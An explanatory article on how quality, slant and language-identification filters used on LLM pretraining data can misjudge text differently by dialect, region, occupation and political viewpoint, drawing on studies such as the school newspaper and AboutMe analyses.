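# Dialect- and viewpoint-dependent errors in the quality and ideology classifiers used on pretraining data

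## What quality and slant classifiers do, and how their errors can depend on the writer

A large language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, which is text that comes mostly from the web and can run to trillions of words. That is too much for people to read, so programs sort it. A quality filter, either a fixed rule or a trained classifier, decides which documents stay in the corpus. A slant classifier labels a document's political leaning, usually as left, neutral or right, and researchers use it to estimate the mix of political views in a corpus. Both can make more mistakes on text by people who write in a certain dialect, come from a certain region or belong to a certain political community. Statisticians call this group-dependent error "differential misclassification".

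### From web page to training text

The raw data comes from a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers start from, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). Selection begins at this stage because no crawler can visit every page, and Common Crawl favours sites that are central to the web's network of links. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, found almost no correlation between how thoroughly Common Crawl had crawled a site and the share of the site's pages that passed a quality filter.

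Developers then extract the text, drop duplicates and identify the language. A language identifier estimates the probability that each page is in, say, English, and developers remove pages that fall below a minimum they choose. Albalak and colleagues report minimums ranging from 0.99 for the C4 corpus to 0.5 for Dolma, where the filter still removed 61.7 per cent of web pages. Next, developers apply rules of thumb, such as removing any page with fewer than 50 words or too many symbols per word. These rules can also remove useful text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, started from 39.1 billion documents, of which a conventional set of rules would have kept 12.7 billion. They kept 34.2 billion by loosening or dropping the rules that threw out formulas and technical outlines, and by letting pages on mathematics, science and code skip this stage.

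The quality classifier usually comes last. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the common recipe. The developer collects a small set of texts that count as good, samples the crawl, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier scores every page between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps the top-scoring fraction. For FineWeb-Edu, a well-known classifier, a large language model instead graded web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learned to reproduce the grades.

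Each stage removed more than half of the remaining text in the pipeline described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Of 100.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text, 47.0 trillion remained after the removal of near-duplicates, 14.9 trillion after the rules, and 6.7 trillion after the classifier's cutoff. Other developers' pipelines are similar, and *FLUX* (2026) calls their core design "largely homogeneous". If one filter misjudges the pages of a group of writers, that group may therefore be missing from many corpora.

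### Selecting text and measuring it

A classifier can be used to select pages, by dropping those that score below a cutoff before training, or to measure a corpus, by counting its labels without removing any pages. For example, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, ran a slant classifier over 473,837 documents from Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open model Olmo 3. It labelled 3.84 per cent of them left-leaning and 2.17 per cent right-leaning.

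The same model can be used to filter text or to measure it. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used the FineWeb-Edu quality classifier, a filter, to compare two programs that extract text from web pages, and found that one yielded nearly 30 per cent more high-scoring text.

A developer filtering pretraining data can tolerate losing good pages as long as enough text remains, and Albalak and colleagues note that developers often accept this loss. When an auditor measures what a corpus contains, however, missed documents lower the count and wrongly flagged ones raise it. Error rates that differ between groups also distort the measured make-up of the whole corpus.

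### Counting the mistakes

A classifier's errors are measured against reference labels, which usually come from human annotators and depend on choices about how to label. For example, *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) uses sentences annotated for 19 human values. The annotations mark each value as absent, unclear or present, and the study counts "unclear" as present. A classifier that doesn't detect a value marked "unclear" is therefore wrong, though it would be right if the study counted only "present" labels.

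This example uses 1,000 invented documents and a classifier that flags those arguing for a political side. Careful readers have labelled every document, and their labels count as correct.

| | Argues for a side | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of documents that have the property (200 of 1,000, or 20 per cent). The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of those 200 that the classifier flags (160, or 80 per cent). The false positive rate is the share of the other 800 that it flags (40, or 5 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged documents that have the property (160 of the 200 flagged, or 80 per cent). Accuracy is the share of all documents that the classifier gets right. Here it is 92 per cent, but a classifier that flagged nothing would still reach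 80 per cent.

The slant classifier of Ceron and colleagues correctly identified 59 per cent of left-leaning news articles and 75 per cent of right-leaning ones. Its precision was 83 per cent for the left-leaning label and 80 per cent for the right-leaning one. They warn that their audit may understate the share of left-leaning documents because the classifier often labelled such documents "neutral".

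Suppose next that the 1,000 documents come from two communities, 500 from each, and that 100 documents in each community argue for a side.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for a side, flagged | 95 | 65 |
| Argue for a side, missed | 5 | 35 |
| Do not, wrongly flagged | 35 | 5 |
| Do not, left alone | 365 | 395 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| True positive rate | 95% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 8.75% | 1.25% |
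| Precision | 73% | 93% |

The two columns add up to the first table. Accuracy is 92 per cent both overall and in each community, yet the classifier misses 5 of A's partisan documents and 35 of B's. Most of its errors in A are nonpartisan documents labelled partisan, while most in B are partisan documents it misses. A developer who checked only accuracy would see no problem, even with separate figures for each community.

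### A score gap is not yet an error

The classifier flags 130 documents from A and 70 from B. In the table above, the two communities are equally partisan, so errors account for the whole gap. The same counts can also arise with equal error rates if A is more partisan than B. Suppose 140 of A's documents and 60 of B's actually argue for a side, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent for both communities. It then flags 112 + 18 = 130 documents in A and 48 + 22 = 70 in B, and every cell of the first table stays the same. Telling the two explanations apart requires reference labels from inside each community.

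A score gap is a difference between groups in the classifier's outputs. An error is an output that disagrees with a stated standard. A true difference is a difference in the groups' texts themselves, so it would also appear in the outputs of an error-free classifier.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) sorts 10.3 million websites by what their creators said about themselves, and its results include a score gap, errors and true differences. The score gap appeared when Lucy and colleagues discarded the pages that scored lowest on CLD2, a common language identifier. Pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages from Northern Europe. They then read paragraphs that language identifiers had classed as non-English. Some were in English but contained names of products, people or places that had misled the software, and these are errors by a standard that hardly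 anyone disputes. Others really were in Chinese, Spanish or Polish, on pages that carried translations or switched between languages, so these reflect a true difference. The figure of 2.4 combines errors and true differences without showing how much each contributes.

### Why "quality" needs a named standard

We can usually tell whether a sentence is English, but "high-quality" has no good definition for pretraining data, as Albalak and colleagues state. In the terms of *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), quality is an unobservable construct, which researchers can measure only through observable proxies that may not match it. Ostendorff uses the word for a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be in pretraining, and adds that this is itself a proxy for the finished model's benchmark results.

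Quality classifiers can rate the same sites differently. DCLM, a classifier whose good examples were instruction data and popular explanations from Reddit, gave the non-English sites in Ostendorff's sample a median score of 0.29 and the English ones 0.0005. A classifier from Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's web corpus, scored the English sites higher, with a median of 0.49 against 0.37 for the non-English ones. Reflection AI tested DCLM and FineWeb-Edu against its own labels, measuring the probability that a classifier ranks a good page above a bad one, where 0.5 is chance. Even with one company's labels, which classifier did better depended on the labeled set. DCLM did better on a small set of deliberately tricky pages (0.65 to 0.52), while FineWeb-Edu did better on an ordinary sample of the web (0.66 to 0.60).

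Whether removing a page helps may also depend on the size of the model and how much it is trained. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but sufficiently large models, with enough training, did best on the unfiltered sample.

It follows that "this filter is wrong about these writers" is an unfinished sentence until someone names the standard. One candidate is resemblance to the chosen good texts. Nait Saada and colleagues show that an ideal classifier of the common kind gives a document *x* the score

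s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good(x) is the probability of *x* among the good texts and p_web(x) its probability in the crawl. A chatty, accurate page on a topic that the good texts never touch gets a low score, and by this standard it should. The score gap would survive a perfect classifier. When researchers find, for instance, that a copy of GPT-3's quality filter scores student newspapers from wealthier areas higher, they have found a gap, and whether it is an error is a further question.

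Another possible standard is a set of written criteria, such as educational value. Some gaps are then intended. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), for example, reports that the educational classifier raises the share of pages on teaching and history and lowers the share on entertainment and travel. Other gaps look like mistakes. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. FineWeb-Edu's mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores of two similar classifiers rose further. If the content stayed the same, the change in style raised the scores. The rewriting may also have made some pages clearer, which would justify part of the rise, but scores went up in all 26 subject areas.

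A third possible standard is a page's effect on the finished model. This is what developers mostly care about, and only training runs can show it. A page can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Slant classification has a milder form of the same problem. Ceron and colleagues label both centrist and nonpolitical texts "neutral" because, they say, even experts cannot consistently tell them apart. An auditor who treats centrism as a distinct position would count different outputs as errors.

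### Dialect and viewpoint

Writers can express the same viewpoint in different dialects, as in "The council be wasting our money" and "The council keeps wasting our money." The first sentence uses the habitual *be* of African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tests 16 automated filters on AAL. "The council keeps saving our money" has the same dialect as the second sentence but expresses the opposite opinion. A slant classifier should respond only to the opinion. It is meant to detect ideology, which is broader than a view on one council. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) describes ideology as a stable cluster of aligned opinions, anchored in shared values.

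Dialect and viewpoint are seldom easy to separate in real text, because people pick up ways of speaking and political opinions from the same families, neighbourhoods and forums. Some word choices directly reflect political views. A writer who prefers "congressperson" to "congressman" probably thinks inclusive language matters, a stance that *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) links to progressives. Communities can also use the same word differently, as *Dialectograms* (2023) found when it compared the Reddit forums r/Democrats and r/Republican.

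If most of the training examples in a dialect carry the same political label, a classifier can score well by learning the dialect, and it will then mislabel writers who use that dialect but hold other opinions. The same correlation makes these errors hard to audit. Errors that cluster in one party's forum might come from its vocabulary, topics or opinions, and simply comparing error rates between forums cannot separate these causes. A better test changes the wording and holds the opinion fixed, much as the Wikipedia experiment changed the style and tried to hold the information fixed.

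## Quality filters trained to imitate reference texts

The usual quality classifier is trained only to distinguish reference texts chosen as good from random web pages. Any difference between the two sets helps it do this, whether or not the difference has anything to do with good writing. If journalists and Wikipedia editors wrote most of the reference texts, the useful differences include subject, formality and article length. OpenAI built such a classifier for GPT-3 in 2020, and Lucy and colleagues list PaLM, LLaMA and the open RedPajama corpus among later projects that used similar filters.

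### From reference texts to a cutoff

The developer first chooses positive and negative examples. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the positives for GPT-3 came from Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted), and the negatives came from unfiltered Common Crawl. Nobody had judged the Common Crawl pages to be bad, so the negatives included many good pages.

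The filter then converts each document into a list of numbers, called features. The simplest features are counts of words and word pairs. Many newer filters instead use an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar lists.

Training gives each feature a weight. In logistic regression, a common method, the score of a document is

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)),

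where x₁, x₂ and so on are the document's features, w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, and b is a constant. A word that is more common in the reference texts than in the crawl tends to get a positive weight, and a word that is rarer there tends to get a negative one. Nothing in the formula refers to accuracy, clarity or usefulness.

OpenAI used a partly random cutoff, rather than keeping only a top-scoring fraction, so that some pages unlike the reference texts would get through. For each document, the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with α = 9 and kept the document if the number was larger than 1 − s, where s is the document's score. The probability of keeping a document is therefore (2 − s)^−9, which is 100 per cent at a score of 1, 42 per cent at 0.9, 2.6 per cent at 0.5 and 0.2 per cent at 0. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open corpus, used the same rule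 with α = 3 and kept 24 per cent of its web text. At α = 9 it would have kept 6 per cent.

### An accident of length

Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier of this kind relied on document length, an irrelevant difference between its reference set and web text. The reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers written by GPT models. These texts are shorter than typical web documents, so the classifier learned to give short documents high scores. Selecting the OpenOrca examples by length did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also used shorter web documents as negative examples, so that length no longer separated the two sets. A classifier trained with a different reference set, KnowledgePile, did not have this bias.

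Scoring short documents higher is an error if the score is meant to measure the quality of the content, but not if it is meant to measure resemblance to OpenOrca, because short documents do resemble OpenOrca more. Grammar can affect scores in the same way. If the reference authors avoid a construction that other writers use every day, using it lowers the scores of those writers' pages, however good the pages are.

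The make-up of the reference texts therefore matters greatly. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined who wrote the reference texts for GPT-3's filter, which include Wikipedia and WebText. Wikipedia has few rural editors. In OpenWebText, a public copy of WebText, 1 per cent of the websites supply 75 per cent of the documents, and the largest suppliers are British and American news outlets such as the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post. Reddit users chose the links from which WebText was built, and in a 2016 survey the paper cites, 43 per cent of Reddit users identified as liberal and 19 per cent as conservative.

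### The school newspaper study

Gururangan and colleagues then asked whose writing the filter scores highly. OpenAI had not released its filter, so they rebuilt it from the published description. They used 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a book collection as positive examples, and 240 million words of Common Crawl as negative examples. Their logistic regression used words and word pairs as features and classified 91.7 per cent of held-out documents correctly.

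The researchers needed text in a single genre by writers from many kinds of places, so they used American high school newspapers. They collected articles from schools that used the same website template, kept those from 2010 to 2019, and dropped schools with fewer than 100 articles. That left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, which they could link to census and election data through ZIP codes and counties. The sample isn't random. The poorest schools may have no online newspaper, and the richest may have their own platforms.

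They first studied 10,000 opinion pieces with a regression, which estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others constant. Topic made the largest difference. A piece entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and a piece about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. Articles containing a first- or second-person pronoun, such as "I" or "you", scored 5 points lower. Together, these factors explained about a third of the variation in scores (R² = 0.336).

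A second regression compared the average score of each school's articles across the 968 schools with complete enough data. An appendix repeats the analysis with the Republican share of the county's vote in the 2016 presidential election as an added factor. The table gives the main results of both. Shares run from 0 to 1, and an asterisk marks an effect that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

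| | Main model | With vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population | −0.069* | −0.021 |
| Share of adults with a degree | 0.059* | 0.067* |
| Median home value, per doubling | 0.010* | 0.003 |
| Number of students, per doubling | 0.006* | 0.006* |
| Public school | 0.015* | 0.017* |
| Republican vote share | not included | −0.114* |
| R² | 0.140 | 0.164 |

The individual effects are modest. In the main model, a school's average score rises by 1 point when home values double or when the share of adults with degrees rises by 17 percentage points. For larger combined differences, the model predicts a gap of about 14 points between a school of 500 students in an entirely rural county, where a fifth of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $100,000, and a school of 2,000 in an entirely urban county, where 70 per cent have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000.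 But all these factors together account for only 14 per cent of the variation between schools' average newspaper scores (R² = 0.14).

A small difference in quality scores can produce a larger relative difference in how often documents are kept. Under OpenAI's random rule, a document that scores 0.40 has a 1.5 per cent chance of being kept and one that scores 0.30 has a 0.8 per cent chance, so the first is 1.7 times as likely to be kept. Gururangan and colleagues measured the scores of the school articles but did not apply this rule to them.

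The school-level model also leaves out topic, length and pronouns, which had much larger effects on individual articles. If rural newspapers print more about the homecoming dance and less about national elections, that alone could lower their scores. Better-funded newspapers may also be better edited, which would make part of the gap a real difference in the writing. The study shows that the filter favors some schools' articles, but because no one graded them, it can't separate these explanations or show that the filter misjudged any article.

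### Republican counties and rural counties

The raw correlation between a school's average score and its county's Republican vote share was −0.33, slightly stronger than the correlations with rural share (−0.30), the share of adults with degrees (0.30) and home values (0.27). This correlation alone does not show a bias against conservative writing.

The appendix gives some support to a political explanation. With vote share in the model, a county that voted 10 points more Republican had scores about 1.1 points lower, while the effects of rural share and home value shrank and were no longer significant. But rural counties mostly vote Republican, so the regression has little basis for separating the effects of the two factors. Gururangan and colleagues left vote share out of their main model because they found wealth and geography a more plausible explanation of student writing than the politics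 of the students' parents. That judgement is reasonable, but the model with vote share fits slightly better.

Neither model measures what the articles argue. Vote share describes a county's adults, but the writers were teenagers who often reported on sports and school events. A liberal student's column from a Republican county counts as Republican. To test whether the filter responds to opinions, researchers would have to compare articles that match in topic and style but take opposite sides.

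Another model in the appendix adds the racial make-up of each school. The shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect. The share of Asian students had a positive effect, which may partly reflect wealth, since schools with more Asian students tend to be in areas with expensive homes. A school's racial make-up is a poor guide to the dialect of its newspaper, so we can't infer from this result how the filter treats AAL.

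### News, exam essays and prize-winning books

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with three human standards, the first of which was factual reliability. They scored 9,900 articles from news sources that a fact-checking site rates as reliable and 7,700 from sources it rates as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value implies that the filter scored the two groups almost identically, with the share of articles below any given score differing by at most about 2 percentage points.

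The second standard was the grade on a writing exam. The researchers ran the filter on 12,100 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which official readers had already graded. The correlation between grade and filter score was 0.12, so grades accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in filter scores. The essay question mattered far more. Their regression predicts a filter score of about 0.74 for a middling essay on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, and about 0.04 for a middling essay on whether it is best to travel in a group. The travel essays may score lower because the question tends to draw out personal experience.

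The third was literary reputation. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, nonfiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored lower than even the self-published novels in the BookCorpus dataset.

Whether these are errors depends on what the score is for. OpenAI called its reference texts a proxy for high-quality documents and did not claim that the filter would detect false news or good poetry. Poems don't look like Wikipedia articles, so a filter designed this way should give them low scores. The essays are the strongest evidence of error, because they are all the same kind of text and have grades from trained readers, yet the filter would still throw out a good essay about travel and keep a bad one about advertising. Anyone who uses the score to measure how well people write will misjudge many of these writers. But the study did not compare error rates between groups of test-takers,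 so it does not establish that the errors differ by group.

### Learning a language model's ratings

FineWeb-Edu uses a newer type of filter, which starts from written criteria instead of reference texts. Hugging Face had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, grade 460,000 web pages using an additive points scale in a prompt that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz reprint. A page gets its first point for basic information on an educational topic and its third for introducing key concepts relevant to school curricula. The fourth point requires a clear and consistent style, and the fifth a style that is easy to follow, so some reward for style is intended. Hugging Face also told the model to concentrate on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages.

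Running Llama over the whole web would cost too much, so Hugging Face trained a small model to predict Llama's grades, using 410,000 of them for training and another 50,000 for testing. The small model computes an embedding of each page and predicts a grade from it. Hugging Face rounded the predictions and kept pages with a grade of 3 or more, which cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the small model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 82 per cent at this cutoff. The test used Llama's own grades as the reference labels, so if Llama misjudged a page and the small model repeated the mistake, the prediction counted as correct.

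The filter can therefore go wrong by failing to copy the rater or by copying the rater's mistakes. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz looked for the second kind of error by giving the prompt to master's students. Three students graded each of 100 pages, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. These were pages whose scores had changed most when they were rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. A higher cutoff would correct the error if Llama overrated all pages equally, but no single cutoff could if it overrated some ways of writing more than others.

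The rewritten pages suggest that style affects a page's score. A chatty review of a cup of tea, which began "Ok, this is one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had," scored 0.52. The Wikipedia-style version, which reported that "a user" had steeped the tea three times and put the chocolate chips directly into the cup, scored 2.76, enough to pass after rounding. An invitation to write haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, while a classroom exercise on binary code, already high at 4.17, barely changed. Overall, rewriting moved about 6 per cent of pages from a score of 2 or less past FineWeb-Edu's cutoff.

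The grade given to the more formal version of the tea review is wrong by the filter's own criteria, because it requires a page to teach something on a school curriculum and neither version does. Errors like this could affect some writers more than others, since some people write informally much more often. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz changed the style of pages without recording who wrote them, so the size of any such difference is unknown.

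### The case for filtering anyway

Developers use these filters because models trained on the filtered text do better on tests. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained models that differed only in their data. Their main measure averages scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 on text that had been filtered by rules and deduplicated, and 30.2 when a classifier had also selected the text. FineWeb-Edu raised a small model's score from 33 to 37 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 46 to 57 per cent on ARC, a set of science questions. Developers are now extending both types of filter to other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), an educational classifier trained only on English examples improved models trained on 21 languages.

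The filters may raise benchmark scores by selecting text that looks like the tests. *Gaperon* (2025) inserted benchmark questions into a large web corpus and scored everything with four classifiers. The classifiers that produce better models also tended to rank the benchmark questions higher. Li and colleagues checked for leakage by deleting the passages of their corpus that matched questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Scores did not fall, so copied questions probably don't explain the gains, though text in the general style of an exam still might.

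The gains also depend on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on the corpus that Li and colleagues filtered with DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu models did better on academic questions and the DCLM models on common sense. Su and colleagues found that the two types of filter pick quite different parts of the web, with only 368 websites appearing in both types' top 1,000. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better than models trained on the unfiltered FineWeb at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse at predicting Reddit, 4chan and tweets in AAL, a drawback that exams do not measure.

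Much of FineWeb-Edu's benefit comes from its choice of subjects and formats. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections. They measured the mix that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters each produced, and built a corpus with the same mix by picking pages at random within each category. This random selection achieved 84 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on nine tests, but only 35 per cent of DCLM's. A developer using FineWeb-Edu could therefore stop ranking pages within a category, where a writer's style would matter most, and lose little on these tests. The loss would be larger with DCLM.

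### Removing bad text

Nait Saada and colleagues found that the usual explanation for the gains, that filtered text resembles the reference texts, is mostly wrong. They trained models on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a web corpus. Accuracy on science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. If the filtered text were becoming more like the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting that set. With most reference sets, their predictions improved at first and then got worse, and some models ended up worse than one trained on unfiltered text.

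An ideal classifier's score rises with the ratio p_good(x) / p_web(x), the text's probability among the reference texts divided by its probability in the crawl. A high score therefore requires a text to be both likely among the reference texts and unlikely in the crawl, and a reference text that looks like an ordinary web page gets a low score. Nait Saada and colleagues divided a reference set into tenths by score and found that stricter filtering made models steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The filter selected against typical web text, much of which is junk, more than it selected for resemblance to the reference set as a whole.

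They then checked whether a developer with unlimited reference text would still want a filter. They used OpenOrca to select the best 20 per cent of the crawl and treated this selection as a new reference set. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1 per cent accuracy. A second model, trained on the 1 per cent of text that scored highest with the new set as the reference, reached 53.8 per cent.

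This supports filtering but undermines the idea that a higher score always means better text. Nait Saada and colleagues proposed a test of that idea. If one set of text is really cleaner than another, a model trained on the cleaner set should predict the dirtier set at least as well as a model trained on the dirtier set itself. This prediction mostly held when they degraded text by scrambling its words, but not when they ranked text by the classifier's scores. Text with middling scores did better on the test than both the bottom 30 per cent and the top 5 per cent.

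A looser cutoff could keep more good text by people who write unlike the reference authors, but it appears to make models worse. When Li and colleagues tested a larger model of 6.9 billion parameters, keeping the top 10 per cent gave a score of 41.0, the top 15 per cent gave 39.8 and the top 20 per cent gave 38.7. However, Gururangan and colleagues cite *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) as showing that aggressive use of GPT-3's type of filter also makes models worse. That paper estimates that OpenAI discarded about 98.7 per cent of its data.

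Changing the reference texts made more difference than changing the cutoff. Li and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent each time and scored 41.0 with instruction data and Reddit explanations as the reference texts, 37.5 with a mix like GPT-3's, 35.7 with Wikipedia alone and 34.7 with pages linked on Reddit. RefinedWeb, which used rules and deduplication but no quality classifier, scored 36.9, though its developers extracted the text with different software. By this measure the GPT-3 mix, which favoured wealthier and more urban schools, was hardly better than no classifier. The case for filtering is much stronger with the newer set of instruction data and Reddit explanations, but Gururangan and colleagues did not test that set on their school newspapers.

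## Language, fluency and format filters: effects by region and occupation

Before a quality classifier scores a page, the page has usually passed two checks that take less compute, a language identifier and a set of fixed rules. Some developers also filter by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. These filters remove a lot of text, and more of it from some regions and occupations than from others, although developers don't use them to judge whether a page is informative.

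### How the filters work

A language identifier uses clues such as short sequences of letters to give each language a probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so evidence that a page is in Malay lowers its probability of being in English. FineWeb kept pages as English only if that probability was at least 0.65, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

The perplexity filter in CCNet, a public program for processing Common Crawl, uses a model that learned from Wikipedia how likely each word is after the four words before it. For a text of N words,

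perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N),

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave the first word, p₂ the second, and so on. If every word had a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity would be 200. In a 50-word text, a single unfamiliar name with a probability of one in a million would raise it to about 237. Developers keep the pages with the lowest perplexity, typically a third or two-thirds of the total.

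The best-known fixed rules come from Gopher, a 2021 language model from DeepMind. Lucy and colleagues applied them to the web pages in their *AboutMe* study. The table lists the rules that affected the most pages, and a page could break more than one.

| A page must | Pages that fail |
|---|---|
| Have between 50 and 100,000 words | 20.1% |
| Not repeat too many lines or phrases | 13.4% |
| Contain at least two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | 9.7% |
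| Have a letter in more than 80% of its words | 3.5% |

The same eight common words appear in a filter for DCLM's corpus, as Mohri and colleagues describe.

### Linking pages to their creators

*AboutMe* is the main study of whose pages these filters remove. Lucy and colleagues searched 24 releases of Common Crawl, from 2020 to 2023, for websites with an "About" page, and paired each "About" page with a random page from the same site. They used the "About" page to learn about the site's creator and ran the filters on the random page. Of the 10.3 million sites, 7.7 million belonged to organisations and 2.6 million to individuals.

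Lucy and colleagues used software to label 6.5 million sites with the country that each site's "About" page mentioned most. The label was correct for 91 per cent of a hand-checked sample. They used a trained model to find the roles that individuals gave themselves, as in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother", and analysed the 780 roles that occurred at least 1,000 times. They also sorted the sites into 50 topics.

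The researchers tested ten filters: the Gopher rules, Wikipedia perplexity, four language identifiers (fastText, CLD2, CLD3 and langdetect) and four classifiers like GPT-3's, each with different reference texts. The Gopher rules pass or fail each page. For the other nine filters, which score pages, the researchers simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth and, separately, keeping only the highest-scoring tenth. CLD2 and langdetect gave so many pages the same top score that they could not select exactly a tenth, so they used a single cutoff for each, which removed 5.2 and 8.7 per cent of pages respectively.

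Some of these simulations are closer to real practice than others. Removing the lowest tenth by fastText score meant a cutoff of 0.68, close to FineWeb's 0.65. The CLD2 cutoff was 0.99, much stricter than The Pile's 0.5. Lucy and colleagues also started with pages that fastText had already scored above 0.5, so they could not count any English pages that fastText had wrongly rejected at that stage.

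### Lower scores for pages from Asia

Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. The largest gap that Lucy and colleagues highlight is CLD2's 2.4-fold difference between Eastern Asia and Northern Europe. The Gopher rules produced a smaller gap, removing 31 per cent of Eastern Asian pages and 26 per cent of Northern European ones.

Part of the CLD2 gap comes from subject matter. One topic, centred on the words "quality", "equipment" and "production", accounts for 29.2 per cent of Eastern Asian sites, and CLD2 removed 13 per cent of all pages in that topic. If CLD2 removed Eastern Asian pages at the average rates for pages inside and outside this topic, it would remove about 7.3 per cent of them, only 1.4 times the overall rate of 5.2 per cent.

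Lucy and colleagues also ran regressions that controlled for topic, page length and whether the creator was an individual. The table combines their estimates for continents with those for the main English-speaking countries. Each value is the difference, in standard deviations, between a page's expected score and that of a similar page from Africa. Perplexity is reversed so that higher always means better.

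| Filter | Asia | US or Canada | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | −0.15 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| CLD2 | −0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CLD3 | −0.17 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| langdetect | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Copy of GPT-3's quality filter | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

Asian pages still score lowest on all four language identifiers, but the gaps are modest. On fastText, the difference between an Asian page and an American one (0.19) is slightly smaller than the effect of halving a page's length (0.21). African pages score almost as high as American ones, so scores are not uniformly low outside the rich English-speaking countries. However, if a minority of Asian pages score very low, the gap in removals could be larger than the gap in average scores suggests.

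Asia has this disadvantage under perplexity but not under the copy of GPT-3's filter, even though both used Wikipedia as a source of good examples. Perplexity behaved more like a language identifier. Across the 50 topics, its average scores correlated at 0.86 with fastText's, but at only 0.38 with those of a classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference set.

### Mislabelled English and multilingual pages

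The paragraphs that the language identifiers classed as non-English included both text in other languages and mislabelled English, which was often full of names. Regions with lower English scores had more of these paragraphs (average correlation −0.79). But the same identifiers produced both the scores and the classifications, so the correlation doesn't show how many of the paragraphs were actually English.

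Names cause trouble for language identifiers because they contain letter sequences from many languages, and a list of names has little English grammar to offset them. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of language identifiers with volunteers' labels for lines of web text. GlotLID, one of the best identifiers in its tests, classified the title of a Fauré piano quartet as Afrikaans and a line of tags naming the Champions League, Liverpool and Real Madrid as Banjar, a language of Indonesia.

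Such mistakes can add up in a large crawl. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus, reports unexpectedly finding two terabytes of text labelled Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers. Most of it was English and German.

Multilingual pages pose a separate problem because most language identifiers assume that a text is in one language. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested identifiers on sentences that mix two languages and checked whether each identifier's two most probable languages were the right ones. For mixed English and Hindi, the best identifier named both languages in 0.44 per cent of sentences. The best result for any pair was 16 per cent, for Basque and Spanish. The identifiers named one of the two languages much more often.

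If a page gives the same text in English and Chinese, its English score may fall below the minimum, and the developer then loses the English half too. This is an error if the developer wants as much English text as possible, but not if they want only pages entirely in English. Filtering by paragraph would save some of the English text, but short paragraphs full of names could then be mislabeled because the classifier would have no surrounding text to use.

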